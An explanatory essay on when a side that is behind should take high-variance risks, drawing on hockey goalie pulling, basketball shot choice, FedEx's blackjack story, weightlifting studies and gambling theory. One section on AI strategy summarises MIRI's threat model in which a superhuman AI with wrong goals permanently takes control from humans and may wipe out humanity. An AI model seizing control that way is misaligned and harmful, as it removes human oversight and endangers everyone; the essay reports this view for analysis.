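# When a losing side should take high-variance risks, and what this means for AI strategy

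## Why a side that is behind might want more risk

In many contests, it matters who wins but not by how much. A side that expects to lose such a contest can sometimes improve its chances by choosing a plan that does worse on average but has less predictable results. Statisticians, economists and political scientists have studied this idea in sport, banking, war and technology races, and people who work on AI strategy now use it.

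The clearest case is in ice hockey, where a team normally plays five skaters and a goalkeeper. When it is a goal down near the end, its coach can replace the goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which leaves the team's own net empty. The US women did this in the Olympic final against Canada on 19 February 2026, and Hilary Knight made it 1–1 with 2:04 left (AP, *US and Canada go to overtime in the women's hockey gold-medal game*, 2026). The Americans won 2–1 in overtime (Sullivan, *In a thrilling comeback win, U.S. women take home Olympic hockey gold*, 2026). The move doesn't always work. Hockey tradition credits it to Art Ross, who tried it as coach of the Boston Bruins when they were a goal down with a minute left in a 1931 playoff game, but neither team scored again and Boston lost.

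Two games are too few to settle the question, so it helps to look at a whole season. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). By those rates, a team with an empty net scores about three times as often as it does at even strength, but its opponent scores more than six times as often. Pulling the goalkeeper therefore worsens a team's goal difference on average. But average goal difference doesn't matter to a team that is one goal down with two minutes left. It needs one goal, and if it concedes instead, it loses a game that it was probably going to lose anyway.

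The mean of a plan is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. A threshold payoff depends only on whether a result passes a line, such as winning or surviving, and not on by how much. Pulling the goalkeeper lowers a trailing team's mean goal difference but raises its chance of reaching the line.

### Same average, different spread

The third term is variance, which measures how widely a plan's possible results spread around the mean. It is the average squared distance of the possible results from the mean, again weighted by probability.

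Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, imagines a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Either kind of shot scores one point on average. A two-pointer yields 0 or 2, each one point from the mean, so its variance is 1. A three-pointer yields 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 one-third of the time, so its variance is 2. The team can therefore double the variance of a shot without lowering its average score by taking a three-pointer instead of a two-pointer.

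Now suppose this team has the last shot of the game, the opponent gets no reply, and overtime is a coin toss. The chance of winning depends on the score before the shot:

| Score before the shot | Average margin after it | Chance of winning with a two-pointer | Chance of winning with a three-pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points down | 2 behind | 0% | 17% |
| Two points down | 1 behind | 25% | 33% |
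| One point down | Level | 50% | 33% |
| Level | 1 ahead | 75% | 67% |

When a team is two points down, making the two-pointer only forces overtime. The team makes that shot 50 percent of the time and wins half of the overtimes, so its chance of winning is 25 percent. The three-pointer wins outright a third of the time. When the team is one point down, a two-pointer is enough to win, so the extra point from the longer shot adds nothing.

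The rule of thumb is that a side that is behind should seek variance and a side that is ahead should avoid it. Skinner states the rule in terms of the expected final score, not the current one. This is why the row for one point down favors the safer shot. A team that is one point down with a shot worth one point on average can expect to finish level, so it has no reason to gamble. A side with a narrow lead that it expects to lose can have a good reason to gamble, even though it is ahead on the scoreboard.

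### Default-alive and default-dead

Startups have their own version of the rule, which also depends on a forecast. The investor Paul Graham (2015) asks founders to assume that expenses stay constant and that revenue keeps growing as it has over the last several months. A company that would then become profitable before its money runs out is "default alive", and one that wouldn't is "default dead". A company that is losing money can still be default alive. Graham reports that half the founders he talks to don't know which theirs is.

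According to conventional startup wisdom, a default-dead company should pursue high-variance plans because its present course ends in failure, while a default-alive company should refuse to bet a large part of its value, even if the expected return is positive.

The usual example is the delivery company FedEx. In the early 1970s it had $5,000 in the bank and a weekly fuel bill of $24,000, payable in advance on Monday. According to Priceonomics, which draws on a book by the company's chief operating officer Roger Frock, the founder Fred Smith had just failed to get money from the defence contractor General Dynamics. He flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. When Frock asked how he could have risked the last of the money, Smith answered, "Without the funds for the fuel companies, we couldn't have flown anyway."

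The trip could make sense even though blackjack favours the house, which meant that playing lowered the company's expected bank balance. Even at a fair table, nobody can turn $5,000 into $24,000 more than about 21 percent of the time (5 divided by 24), because a higher success rate would make the average result larger than the stake. But if the fleet would otherwise have been grounded, a chance of one in five or a bit less was much better than none.

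The story is very weak evidence that such gambles work, though. Only Smith knew the full details of the trip. People also retell it because he won, and they probably wouldn't retell the story of a founder who lost his company's last $5,000 in a casino. In Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack*, Smith calls the win an omen that "wasn't decisive". The winnings kept the company going for about a week. It lasted longer because employees delayed cashing their pay cheques and because lenders and investors provided money in the following months.

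The advice uses Graham's vocabulary, but he doesn't give it himself. He wants a default-dead company to work out how to change its trajectory, which in his experience usually means fixing a product that is only moderately appealing. He warns against hiring quickly in the hope that growth will follow. He also thinks "kill-or-cure" strategies suit venture capitalists much better than founders, because an investor with stakes in many startups can let most of them die if a few become enormous, while a founder has one company and wants above all for it to survive.

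This disagrees with the conventional wisdom, but less than it first appears to. Hiring fast on the strength of a mediocre product widens the spread of results and also makes the likely result much worse. A founder who cares only about survival should turn that down for the same reason that a basketball team should turn down a shot from its own half when it has time for a better one. Variance helps a side that is behind only when it raises the chance of winning or surviving, which many reckless plans fail to do.

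### What the rule needs

The rule of thumb that a side that is behind should take more risk depends on five conditions: the payoff depends on reaching a threshold, there is a limit to how bad the outcome can get, the gamble doesn't lower the average result too much, little time is left, and the side that gambles bears the losses. Most of these hold so reliably in sport that they are easy to forget.

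Outside sport, payoffs often vary by degree instead of depending only on who wins. A failing company can sometimes sell itself, or close early and return what is left to its investors, and in either case every dollar it still has adds to what they get back. The more a payoff varies by degree, the more the mean outcome matters and the weaker the case for taking risks that increase variance.

A floor is a level below which further losses leave the side no worse off. A strict threshold payoff has a floor at the threshold, because every result below it counts the same. In practice, losses below a floor can still do some harm. This is true even in hockey, though only very slightly. Asness and Brown note that the NHL's last tiebreaker for playoff places is goal difference over the whole season, so conceding a goal into an empty net can in principle hurt a team later. Smith's floor was firmer, at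 least as he saw it, because $5,000 would not have bought the week's fuel. If the company could have kept flying on credit, the $5,000 would have been worth protecting.

Taking more risk usually lowers a side's average result, and how large a reduction it should accept depends on how far behind it is. In the basketball example, the riskier shot did not lower the average because both shots averaged one point. Suppose the team's three-point shooting gets worse while everything else stays the same. At two points down, the three-pointer remains the better choice until its success rate falls to 25 percent, at which point it averages a quarter fewer points than the two-pointer. At three points down, the three-pointer is better at any success rate above zero, because a two-pointer cannot save the game.

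A side that is behind has less reason to gamble when it has plenty of time left. Luck tends to even out over a long contest, and Skinner shows that a team with very many plays left should choose whatever scores best on average. A side with time also has other ways to recover. Graham uses the term "fatal pinch" for a company that is default-dead (on course to run out of money before it becomes profitable), growing slowly and too short of time to fix it. The same company had better options than a gamble a year earlier, which is why he tells founders to start asking too early whether they are default-dead. But a side that waits too long may have no useful gamble left.

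When the last condition fails and other people bear the gambler's losses, the gambler has more reason to gamble, but we can no longer infer that the gamble is good for everyone affected. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank may take a bad bet because success would rescue them while depositors or taxpayers absorb most of the extra loss, which economists call gambling for resurrection. This was also true of FedEx to a small degree. Smith had put a good part of his own wealth into the company, but it also ran on other people's loans and investments, and the $5,000 he took to Las Vegas belonged to the company.

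### Two groups in AI that might gamble

The same reasoning could apply to two quite different groups of people in AI.

One group that might want more risk is companies and states that are behind in developing AI. Chinese developers are the obvious example in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that their models may be up to nine months behind the competition. The causes listed include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A company or state in this position might, for example, cut back on safety testing or stake most of its computing power on an unproven method.

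Whether a side that is behind has reason to take more risk depends on what second place is worth. If the first developer to reach some level of capability can pull away for good, the race has something like a threshold payoff, and a developer that is behind is in the same position as the hockey team. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives some reason to think that a developer can instead do well from the middle of the pack. He contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, each of which he considers strong enough to reshape the economics of the industry. A company that can do that from behind has something to lose, so it has less reason to bet everything on getting in front. But a government convinced that the winner takes all may gamble even if it is wrong.

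The other group is people and organisations who believe that the world is handling the risks of AI badly and who consider long-shot plans, which will probably fail but would change the outcome greatly if they worked. They worry about human survival, usually for the reasons set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, so nobody can reliably give a system the intended goals or predict how it will act in new situations. If a system had the wrong goals and was far more capable than humans, it could permanently take control from them. It might then wipe out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

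People dispute how likely this is, and MIRI is near the pessimistic end. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal for an international halt calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The halt is a good first example of a long shot. In the published version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. The plan's low odds therefore come mainly from politics, which can change. Later in 2026, MIRI pointed to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown of the industry.

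Some people who think about AI risk borrow the startup terms and ask whether humanity is default-alive or default-dead. The answer depends partly on which default they mean. Without advanced AI, humanity would quite likely last for a very long time, but everyone alive today would still die within decades, so someone who hopes AI will cure ageing might personally favour a gamble that is terrible for the species. If AI development continues as it is, the answer depends on how dangerous that course is, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

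This group also has much more to lose from a failed gamble than a hockey team that is behind. If catastrophe were certain, a failed plan would do little further harm, and almost any chance of success would justify trying. But if humanity has, say, a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe without the plan, a plan that backfires can destroy a future that was more likely than not to go well. Everyone would bear that loss, including people who never agreed to the risk.

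## How much average performance is extra variance worth?

A riskier plan usually has a worse average result, so a side that is behind has to decide how much average performance to give up for more variance.

### The break-even rule

The simplest model treats the whole contest as one random draw. Suppose the final margin (the side's score minus its opponent's) follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is easier to work with here because it has the same units as the score, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The side wins if the margin is above zero, so:

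chance of winning = Φ(m/s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent and Φ(−1) is about 16 percent. The chance of winning depends only on the ratio m/s. A side that expects to lose has a negative ratio, which it can bring closer to zero by raising its mean or widening its spread.

Suppose a side expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The ratio of its expected margin to its standard deviation is −1, and its chance of winning is about 16 percent. If it switches to a plan that makes the expected defeat 2 points worse but raises the standard deviation to 15, the ratio becomes −12/15, or −0.8, and its chance of winning rises to about 21 percent.

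To get the general rule, let d be the number of points by which the side expects to lose. The riskier plan multiplies the standard deviation by k, which is greater than 1, and costs c points of the mean. The ratio changes from −d/s to −(d + c)/(ks). The new ratio is closer to zero when (d + c)/k is less than d, so the plan helps exactly when:

c < d(k − 1)

The largest drop in average performance worth accepting depends only on how far behind the side expects to finish and the factor k by which the plan widens the spread, not on the original standard deviation. In the example, k is 1.5, so the side should accept a drop of up to 5 points in its expected margin, and the plan lowers it by only 2.

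The next table applies that plan to sides in different positions, all starting with a standard deviation of 10:

| Expected result with the usual plan | Chance of winning with the usual plan | Chance with the riskier plan | Highest price worth paying for the wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ahead | 84% | 70% | None: the mean would have to rise by 5 |
| Level | 50% | 45% | 0 points |
| 4 behind | 34% | 34% | 2 points |
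| 10 behind | 16% | 21% | 5 points |
| 20 behind | 2.3% | 7.1% | 10 points |
| 40 behind | 0.003% | 0.3% | 20 points |

The plan that helps the underdog would badly hurt a favourite that used it. A favourite should instead give up some average performance to make the result more predictable. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) describes a team protecting a three-point lead in the last seconds. An earlier analysis found that the team should generally foul on purpose, which gives the opponent two free throws but takes away the three-pointer that would tie the game.

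The gain from fouling may be small, though. An analysis by the Canadian broadcaster TSN found little difference between fouling and playing on, partly because a team with that lead will probably win anyway. Over five seasons, teams that were three points down in the final 24 seconds made only 18.9 percent of their threes, because the defence expected them to shoot from there. The earlier basketball example used a success rate of one third, which gave the trailing team a 17 percent chance of winning. At 18.9 percent, the chance is about 9 percent. The three-pointer is still the right shot, but it is worth much less than it would be at the team's usual accuracy.

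The last column of the table keeps growing as the deficit grows, but the benefit doesn't. With this particular plan, the gain in the chance of winning peaks at about 6 percentage points, when the side expects to lose by roughly 15, and is only about a quarter of a percentage point when it expects to lose by 40. Under the model, that side should still give up as many as 20 points of average performance for the extra variance, but only because the model assumes that nothing except winning has any value. If the side cares even slightly about the size of its defeat, a gain that small may not be worth the lost points. Skinner mentions that a coach might care because a truly embarrassing loss could get him fired.

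### When a wider spread doesn't help

In this model, an underdog can become the favourite only by improving its average, not by adding variance. If a side expects to lose by 10 and can increase its variance without lowering its average, a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 31 percent chance of winning, 40 gives it 40 percent and 100 gives it 46 percent. The chance approaches 50 percent but never reaches it, because a bell curve is symmetric around its mean, and when that mean is a loss, more than half of the possible results are losses too.

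Lopsided gambles can break this limit. A plan that wins by 1 point 90 percent of the time and loses by 19 points the other 10 percent loses by 1 point on average. The better plan is the one with more probability beyond the threshold, and mean and variance are enough to identify it only when the plans' outcome distributions have roughly the same shape.

For the same reason, extra variance is worthless if every possible outcome is still a loss. Suppose a side that is certain to lose by 10 switches to a plan that loses by 1 half of the time and by 19 the other half. The mean is unchanged and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 9, but the side still can't win.

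Missing shots on purpose is a less artificial example. A team that makes 60 percent of its shots could make its score more variable by deliberately missing enough to bring that down to 50 percent, where the variance of each shot is highest. But each deliberate miss gives up a possible basket, so it can only lower the team's score. Skinner notes that, if plays are independent, a team never improves its chance of winning this way.

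### Skinner's method for basketball

To use the break-even rule, a team has to know what a change of tactics does to its mean and its spread. Skinner's method gets both from success rates. It assumes that each play is independent of the others, so that making one shot doesn't change the chance of making the next. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If a team runs a play N times, and the play is worth v points and succeeds with probability p, then:

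mean score = vNp

variance of the score = v²Np(1 − p)

A team that uses several kinds of play adds up their means and variances, then does the same for its opponent. The variance of the final margin is the sum of the two teams' variances. Skinner's rule is to choose the strategy with the highest ratio of expected margin to its standard deviation, which is m/s in the simple model.

In one of his examples, a team makes 50 percent of its two-pointers and 30 percent of its three-pointers. Its opponent shoots only twos and makes 55 percent. For each possession:

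- A two-pointer averages 1 point, with a variance of 1.
- A three-pointer averages 0.9 points, with a variance of 1.89.
- The opponent averages 1.1 points, with a variance of 0.99.

Switching from twos to threes lowers the team's average score by 10 percent and raises the variance of that score by about 90 percent. The variance of the margin rises less, from 1.99 to 2.88 per pair of possessions, or about 45 percent, because the margin also includes the opponent's variance, which doesn't change. The break-even rule uses the margin's standard deviation, which rises by only 20 percent.

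Suppose each team has 20 possessions left. If the weaker team keeps shooting twos, it expects to fall another 2 points behind. If it shoots only threes, it expects to fall another 4 behind, so switching worsens its expected margin by 2 points. With k equal to 1.20, the extra variance makes up for this only if the team would otherwise expect to lose by about 10 or more, which means it must already be down by about 8. Skinner's general result is that this team should switch when it trails by more than 0.39 points for each possession it has left.

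Even then, the switch helps only a little. By the same approximation, it raises a team's chance of winning from about 1.3 percent to about 1.8 percent when the team is 12 points down with 20 possessions left. If the team is only 4 points down, the switch lowers its chance from about 17 percent to about 15 percent. Shooting threes as soon as a team falls behind can therefore reduce its chance of winning by more than waiting until it is nearly beaten would raise it.

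The example assumes the team makes 30 percent of its threes however many it takes. In practice, defenders adjust to a play they see often. Skinner also considers a team whose two-point accuracy stays at 50 percent while its three-point accuracy falls steadily, from 50 percent when none of its shots are threes to 10 percent when all of them are. This team scores most on average when about 21 percent of its shots are threes. Up to that point, extra threes raise both the mean and the variance, so even a favourite may want them. Beyond it, each further three lowers the average by more than the one before. A team that is behind should take more threes than usual, but often it shouldn't take only threes.

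A team can also raise the variance of the margin without changing the kind of shot it takes. *What Strategies Are Risky?* (Journal of Basketball Studies, 1996) discusses several ways to do this, including the press, in which defenders challenge the other team aggressively instead of waiting near their own basket. A press often leads either to points for the defending team or to an easy basket for its opponent, so one team's good spells are more likely to coincide with the other's bad ones. The gap between the scores then varies more, even if neither team's score does.

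Skinner's shortcut works well when many plays remain, but it can be badly wrong for long shots. He illustrates this with American football. A team might choose between a 10-yard pass that works 25 percent of the time and a 50-yard "Hail Mary" pass that works 2 percent of the time. Suppose the team needs 50 yards in ten plays, ignoring football's other rules. The bell-curve shortcut gives either pass about a 3.5 percent chance of getting there. The exact chances are 18 percent for the Hail Mary, which has to work only once, and 8 percent for the short pass, which has to work at least five times.

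The Hail Mary averages only 1 yard per attempt, against 2.5 for the short pass, so a coach comparing averages would reject the Hail Mary. Using the bell curve instead would make the two plays look about equal. When a plan's value comes from one rare success, estimating the chance of that success directly is better than either method.

### What basketball teams do

It is hard to tell whether real teams give up a sensible amount of average performance for extra variance, because a trailing team may play differently for other reasons. Goldman and Rao, in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, avoid this problem by comparing a team's three-point shots with its own two-point shots in four years of play-by-play data from the National Basketball Association (NBA).

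As time runs out, a trailing team should value variance more, so it should take three-point shots that it would normally turn down for scoring too little on average. Its success rate on threes should then fall relative to its success rate on twos. If it doesn't, the team is taking too few threes. A leading team should increasingly avoid variance and take only the best threes.

Goldman and Rao found strong evidence that trailing teams meet this condition, but leading teams don't. A team whose lead is shrinking should move back towards maximising points, but teams in this position become more cautious. Goldman and Rao's later work, as summarised by Skinner and Goldman, showed that players also take more risk when their team has a large lead, which is when they have the most reason to avoid it. Trailing teams also shot better in general, perhaps because being behind motivated them, but they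 improved on both kinds of shot, so this shouldn't distort a comparison between them.

Using data from the 2007–08 NBA season, Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann also found that teams shoot a larger share of threes when they are behind. But the extra risk was inefficient in the vast majority of cases, and it raised the chance of winning only for teams that were a long way behind.

The two findings are compatible. Goldman and Rao's condition is about the direction in which a team should adjust, and a team can adjust in the right direction too early or by too much. Skinner's example shows how easily this could happen, since his weaker team has good reason to take a few more threes than usual long before it has good reason to take only threes. On this evidence, professional teams understand that being behind is a reason to take risks, but they often give up too much average performance for the extra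 variance.

### What weightlifters do

Olympic weightlifting gives a cleaner measure of risk because lifters have to announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can separate how much risk a lifter took from how well the lifter performed. Each lifter gets three attempts at the snatch and three at the clean and jerk, and the heaviest successful lift of each type counts. A heavier attempt is riskier because it adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

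Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used 41,550 observations of 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Better lifters tend both to rank higher and to lift more, so comparing different lifters would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero instead compared the same lifter at different ranks within the same competition. They could do this because a lifter's best and worst ranks during an event differed by 6.4 places on average.

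Lifters took more risk the further behind they were, but only down to sixth place. The weight they announced rose from first place to sixth, then fell, and from about seventeenth place down it was no different from a leader's. The simpler estimates put the gap between first and sixth place at 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Estimates that allow for the effect of earlier attempts on a lifter's current rank put it at 1.8 kg or more. This is a substantial difference, since lifters typically add about 3 kg from one attempt to the next.

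Lifters also responded to the medal cutoff, announcing about 0.24 kg more in fourth place than in third. This difference was bigger than between any other neighbouring ranks except first and second. A threshold payoff should produce this pattern, because a lifter in fourth place can gain a medal, while one in third already has a medal to lose. The distance to nearby rivals had a larger effect. Lifters announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above was close and the rival below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true.

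The decline below sixth place fits the pattern in the table, where the actual gain from a gamble is largest at a moderate deficit and then almost disappears, even though under the break-even rule a side that is further behind should be willing to give up more average performance for extra variance. A successful lift moved a competitor in tenth place up by only 1.6 places on average. A lifter who can't reach a medal may as well try to finish as high as possible, which makes the payoff much less like a threshold.

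These risks also turned out better than the extra weight alone would suggest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg in sixth place lowered it by about 2 points. But at any given weight, lifters were at least 10 points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think that leaders probably suffer from psychological pressure. Tiredness didn't explain the difference, and lifters also did worse in closer contests and at more prestigious events. Lifters seem to take more risk at roughly the ranks where it is most useful, though these results don't prove that they choose the weights that give them the best chance of a medal.

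*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found a similar response in amateur bench-press competitions, which offer no prize money. In its main analysis of 246,521 observations, lifters raised their own third attempt by about 0.4 kg for every extra kilogram that the rival just above them was likely to attempt, and by about 0.06 kg for every extra kilogram from the rival just below.

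But when a lifter's third attempt was heavy enough to overtake the rival ranked above, it succeeded 3.8 percentage points less often than other attempts at comparable weights. Third attempts succeed only about 40 percent of the time, so this is a noticeable loss. A lifter who judged the odds from ordinary attempts would be a little too optimistic about an attempt that could change the result.

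## When to start gambling

The break-even rule treats a contest as a single draw, so it can show whether a gamble is worth taking but not when to take it. A side that gambles early gives the gamble more time to work, but it is also exposed to the downside for longer and gives up the chance to recover without gambling.

### The best time to pull the goalkeeper

Asness and Brown calculate when a trailing ice hockey team should pull its goalkeeper. Their model divides the game into ten-second steps. While both goalkeepers are on the ice, each team has a 0.65 percent chance of scoring in each step. When the trailing team pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97 percent and its opponent's to 4.3 percent.

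The model measures results in league points, not goals. A win earns two points and a loss in normal time earns none. If the score is tied after normal time, the game goes to overtime, where even the loser gets a point. A tie at the end of normal time is therefore worth 1.5 points on average to each of two equal teams.

The calculation starts at the end of the game and works backwards. With ten seconds left, a team that is a goal down has a 0.65 percent chance of equalising if it keeps its goalkeeper and a 1.97 percent chance if it doesn't, so its position is worth about 0.01 or 0.03 points respectively. With 20 seconds left, the team can score, concede or do neither in the next ten seconds, and the value of each resulting position is known from the previous step. Weighting those values by their probabilities gives about 0.06 points for pulling the goalkeeper now and 0.04 for waiting another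 ten seconds. Repeating this step gives the better choice for every score and time.

It is obvious that the team should act in the last few seconds, but less obvious why it shouldn't act at the start of the game. The next table uses the model's rates to show how likely a team that is a goal down is to score the next goal before time runs out:

| Time left | Goalkeeper stays on | Goalkeeper comes off now |
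|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4% | 10% |
| 6 minutes | 19% | 28% |
| 12 minutes | 31% | 31% |
| 20 minutes | 40% | 31% |

An empty net makes a goal much more likely, but the trailing team scores only 31 percent of the goals while its net is empty, compared with half at even strength. In the last minute, the main danger is that nobody scores, so the team should accept worse odds of scoring the next goal to make a goal more likely. With 20 minutes left, somebody will probably score anyway, so the team should keep its goalie in and take the better odds.

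The team shouldn't necessarily act at 12 minutes, because it can also act later. According to *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey* (Beaudoin and Swartz, 2010), the first paper on the subject, published in 1976, compared pulling the goalkeeper at a given moment only with never pulling him. Asness and Brown also allow for pulling him later, and find that a team one goal down should pull him with 6:10 left.

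A team two goals down should pull its goalkeeper with 13:00 left. If it then scores, it should put the goalkeeper back until 6:10 remains. At three goals down, the best time is with 23:40 left, before the third and final period begins. Asness and Brown admit that their simplifications are much less reliable in cases like this one.

An earlier draft by Asness and Brown, from March 2018, recommended pulling the goalkeeper with 5:40 left when one goal down and 11:40 left when two down. The statistician Michael Lopez found an error in the two teams' scoring rates with the goalkeeper off, which the draft put at 1.18 and 2.58 percent, and the October 2018 draft corrected them. Both rates had been too low by the same proportion, so the recommended times changed fairly little. But the estimated benefit of perfect timing, compared with never pulling the goalkeeper, more than doubled, from 1.76 to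 4.18 league points over an 82-game season.

### Coaches act earlier than they used to

NHL coaches traditionally waited much longer than this to pull the goalie. Beaudoin and Swartz quote Andy Murray, then head coach of the St. Louis Blues, whose rule of thumb was to do it with about one minute left when down a goal and two minutes left when down two.

Coaches have since become bolder. When teams trailed by one goal, the average time left when they pulled the goalkeeper rose from 1:13 in the 2013–14 season to 1:46 in 2019–20, then slipped to 1:37 in 2020–21, according to figures from the analyst Meghan Hall in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022). But Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) found no particular increase in boldness in recent seasons among coaches who were two goals down.

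The trend seems to have continued. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, reports that teams now pull the goalie earlier, largely because of analytics. He cites recommended times of 2:30 left when a goal down and 4:00 to 4:30 left when two down. These are not averages of what coaches do, but even they are much later in the game than Asness and Brown's times.

The remaining delay may not reduce a team's chances very much. By Asness and Brown's rates, a team that is a goal down with six minutes left draws level at some point about 31 percent of the time if it pulls the goalkeeper at once, 28 percent if it waits until 2:30 is left, and 24 percent if it waits until the last minute. These figures include comebacks from two goals down, on the assumption that a team still waiting pulls its goalkeeper if it falls two behind. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with two and a half minutes left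 instead of one therefore gets about half of the available gain.

### Why coaches wait

Asness and Brown think coaches delay mainly to avoid blame. A team wants league points, but its coach also wants to look good at his job. In their example, a coach who is losing 0–2 pulls his goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 0–5, and everybody criticises him. A coach who waits until the final minute and loses 1–2 can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. Neither team earns a point, but people notice a failed action much more than a missed opportunity, so a coach has a reason to take too little risk even when he knows the odds.

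In a junior hockey playoff game in 2009, Patrick Roy's Quebec Remparts were losing 3–0 with more than 12 minutes left when two opponents went to the penalty box. Roy replaced his goalkeeper with an extra attacker, giving his team six skaters against three. The other team scored into the empty net and won 4–1. Some fans called the decision "stupid" on the radio, while others pointed out that the same move had produced a goal 16 days earlier.

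Failures are also easier to see than the odds behind them. During a poor start to the 2021–22 season, the Seattle Kraken spent nearly 20 minutes with an empty net over nine attempts and conceded seven goals. Their coach, Dave Hakstol, later said that pulling the goalie very early had not worked with that group, and that a team should use such results to find its best formula. By Asness and Brown's rates, an average team would concede about five goals in that time, so the two extra goals could easily be bad luck.

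Hakstol also gave a reason for waiting that is unrelated to blame. Players usually stay on the ice for about a minute at a time, so a coach who acts with three or four minutes left will also need his second-best group of attackers. The model doesn't account for this. Its rates come from games in which coaches mostly acted late and could use their best players throughout, so it may overestimate how well a team would do over six minutes. However, Asness and Brown find that the attacking team should still act with about four minutes left if its scoring rate were 25 percent lower. The rate would have to be 60 percent lower for one minute to be about right. Tired or weaker players could explain why a coach doesn't act with six minutes left, but probably not why coaches used to wait until the last minute.

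Coaches might also be waiting for a good moment. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, add the position of the puck to Asness and Brown's model. They assume that a team can't concede in the next ten seconds if the puck is at the opponent's end, and can't score if it is at its own. They also assume that a coach who changes his mind has to wait 60 seconds to put the goalkeeper back, since play has to stop first. The best times then depend heavily on where the puck is:

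| Position of the puck | One goal down | Two goals down |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's end | 9:10 left | 19:40 left |
| Middle of the rink | 5:30 left | 12:40 left |
| Team's own end | 0:10 left | 0:20 left |

A coach who keeps his goalkeeper on with five minutes left may be waiting for his team to get the puck to the other end rather than being timid. Lambert says that a spell of possession there often prompts the change. But the puck changes ends constantly and play restarts with a face-off about once a minute, so a team will usually get a suitable moment well before the last minute.

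Zaman and Tan think blame matters here too. They say coaches need "air cover", a justification that fans will accept, and that a face-off near the opponent's net provides one. This is plausible, but their model only calculates the best times, so it can't show what coaches are afraid of.

Penalties pose a more serious challenge to the 6:10 figure. A sixth attacker is a much better gamble when an opponent is in the penalty box. In Beaudoin and Swartz's data from 2007–08, teams attacking with six against four scored every 5.5 minutes and conceded every 4.8. With six against five, they scored every 8.5 minutes and conceded about every three. A team that waits may get the chance to attack six against four. Asness and Brown say this is the main reason Beaudoin and Swartz's simulation puts the best time later, at about three minutes left for a visiting team that is a goal down with both sides at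 full strength. However, pulling the goalkeeper also seems to draw penalties. While one team had an empty net, referees penalised its opponents 84 times and the team itself only 44 times.

By the three-minute standard, a coach who acts with 2:30 left is only 30 seconds late. The studies that Asness and Brown review give different best times, but all are earlier than coaches usually acted. There is therefore strong evidence that coaches who waited until one minute was left were too cautious, but much weaker evidence that today's bolder coaches are.

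It is less clear how much of the old caution came from fear of blame. If coaches were weighing blame against league points, they should have pulled the goalie earlier when a point mattered more. But Hockey Graphs found that teams within two points of a playoff place pulled no earlier than others, which looks more like habit. Asness and Brown note that people judge an action against what is normal, so pulling early should attract less blame as more coaches do it. The gradual change since 2013 is consistent with this account, but also with coaches simply learning from published research.

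### Bold play and timid play

A hockey team gambles because the clock is running out. A casino gambler may have no deadline, but the odds of each bet still affect how she should play.

Suppose a gambler has 5 units of money and needs 20. She can bet any whole number of units she has, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. She plays until she reaches 20 or has nothing left. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two strategies. Timid play means betting one unit every time. Bold play means betting everything she has, or just enough to reach 20 if that is less.

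With bold play, she has to win twice in a row, going from 5 to 10 and then to 20. If p is the chance of winning a single bet, she succeeds with probability p². With timid play, her money drifts up and down one unit at a time. If she starts with x units, needs a, and p isn't exactly one half, then:

chance of success = (rˣ − 1)/(rᵃ − 1), where r = (1 − p)/p

At exactly even odds, the chance is simply x/a. The results for 5 units and a target of 20 are:

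| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play succeeds | Timid play succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 18/38, or about 47% (red on an American roulette wheel) | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 30% | 65% |

At the roulette table, the casino keeps an average of one nineteenth of every unit staked. The bold gambler stakes an average of about 10 units in total before she stops, so she expects to lose about half a unit. The timid gambler risks less on each bet but makes an average of about 59 one-unit bets, so she expects to lose about three units. If the chance of winning each bet is 55 percent instead, each unit staked earns the gambler an average of a tenth of a unit, so she wants to stake as much in total as she can before the game ends. Timid play lets her do this by making about 79 one-unit bets.

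Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in the 1960s that when each bet is unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. Timid play is optimal when each bet is favourable and there is a minimum stake. Siegrist proves both results by checking whether the gambler could ever do better by changing her next bet and then returning to the original strategy. If she never could, the strategy is optimal.

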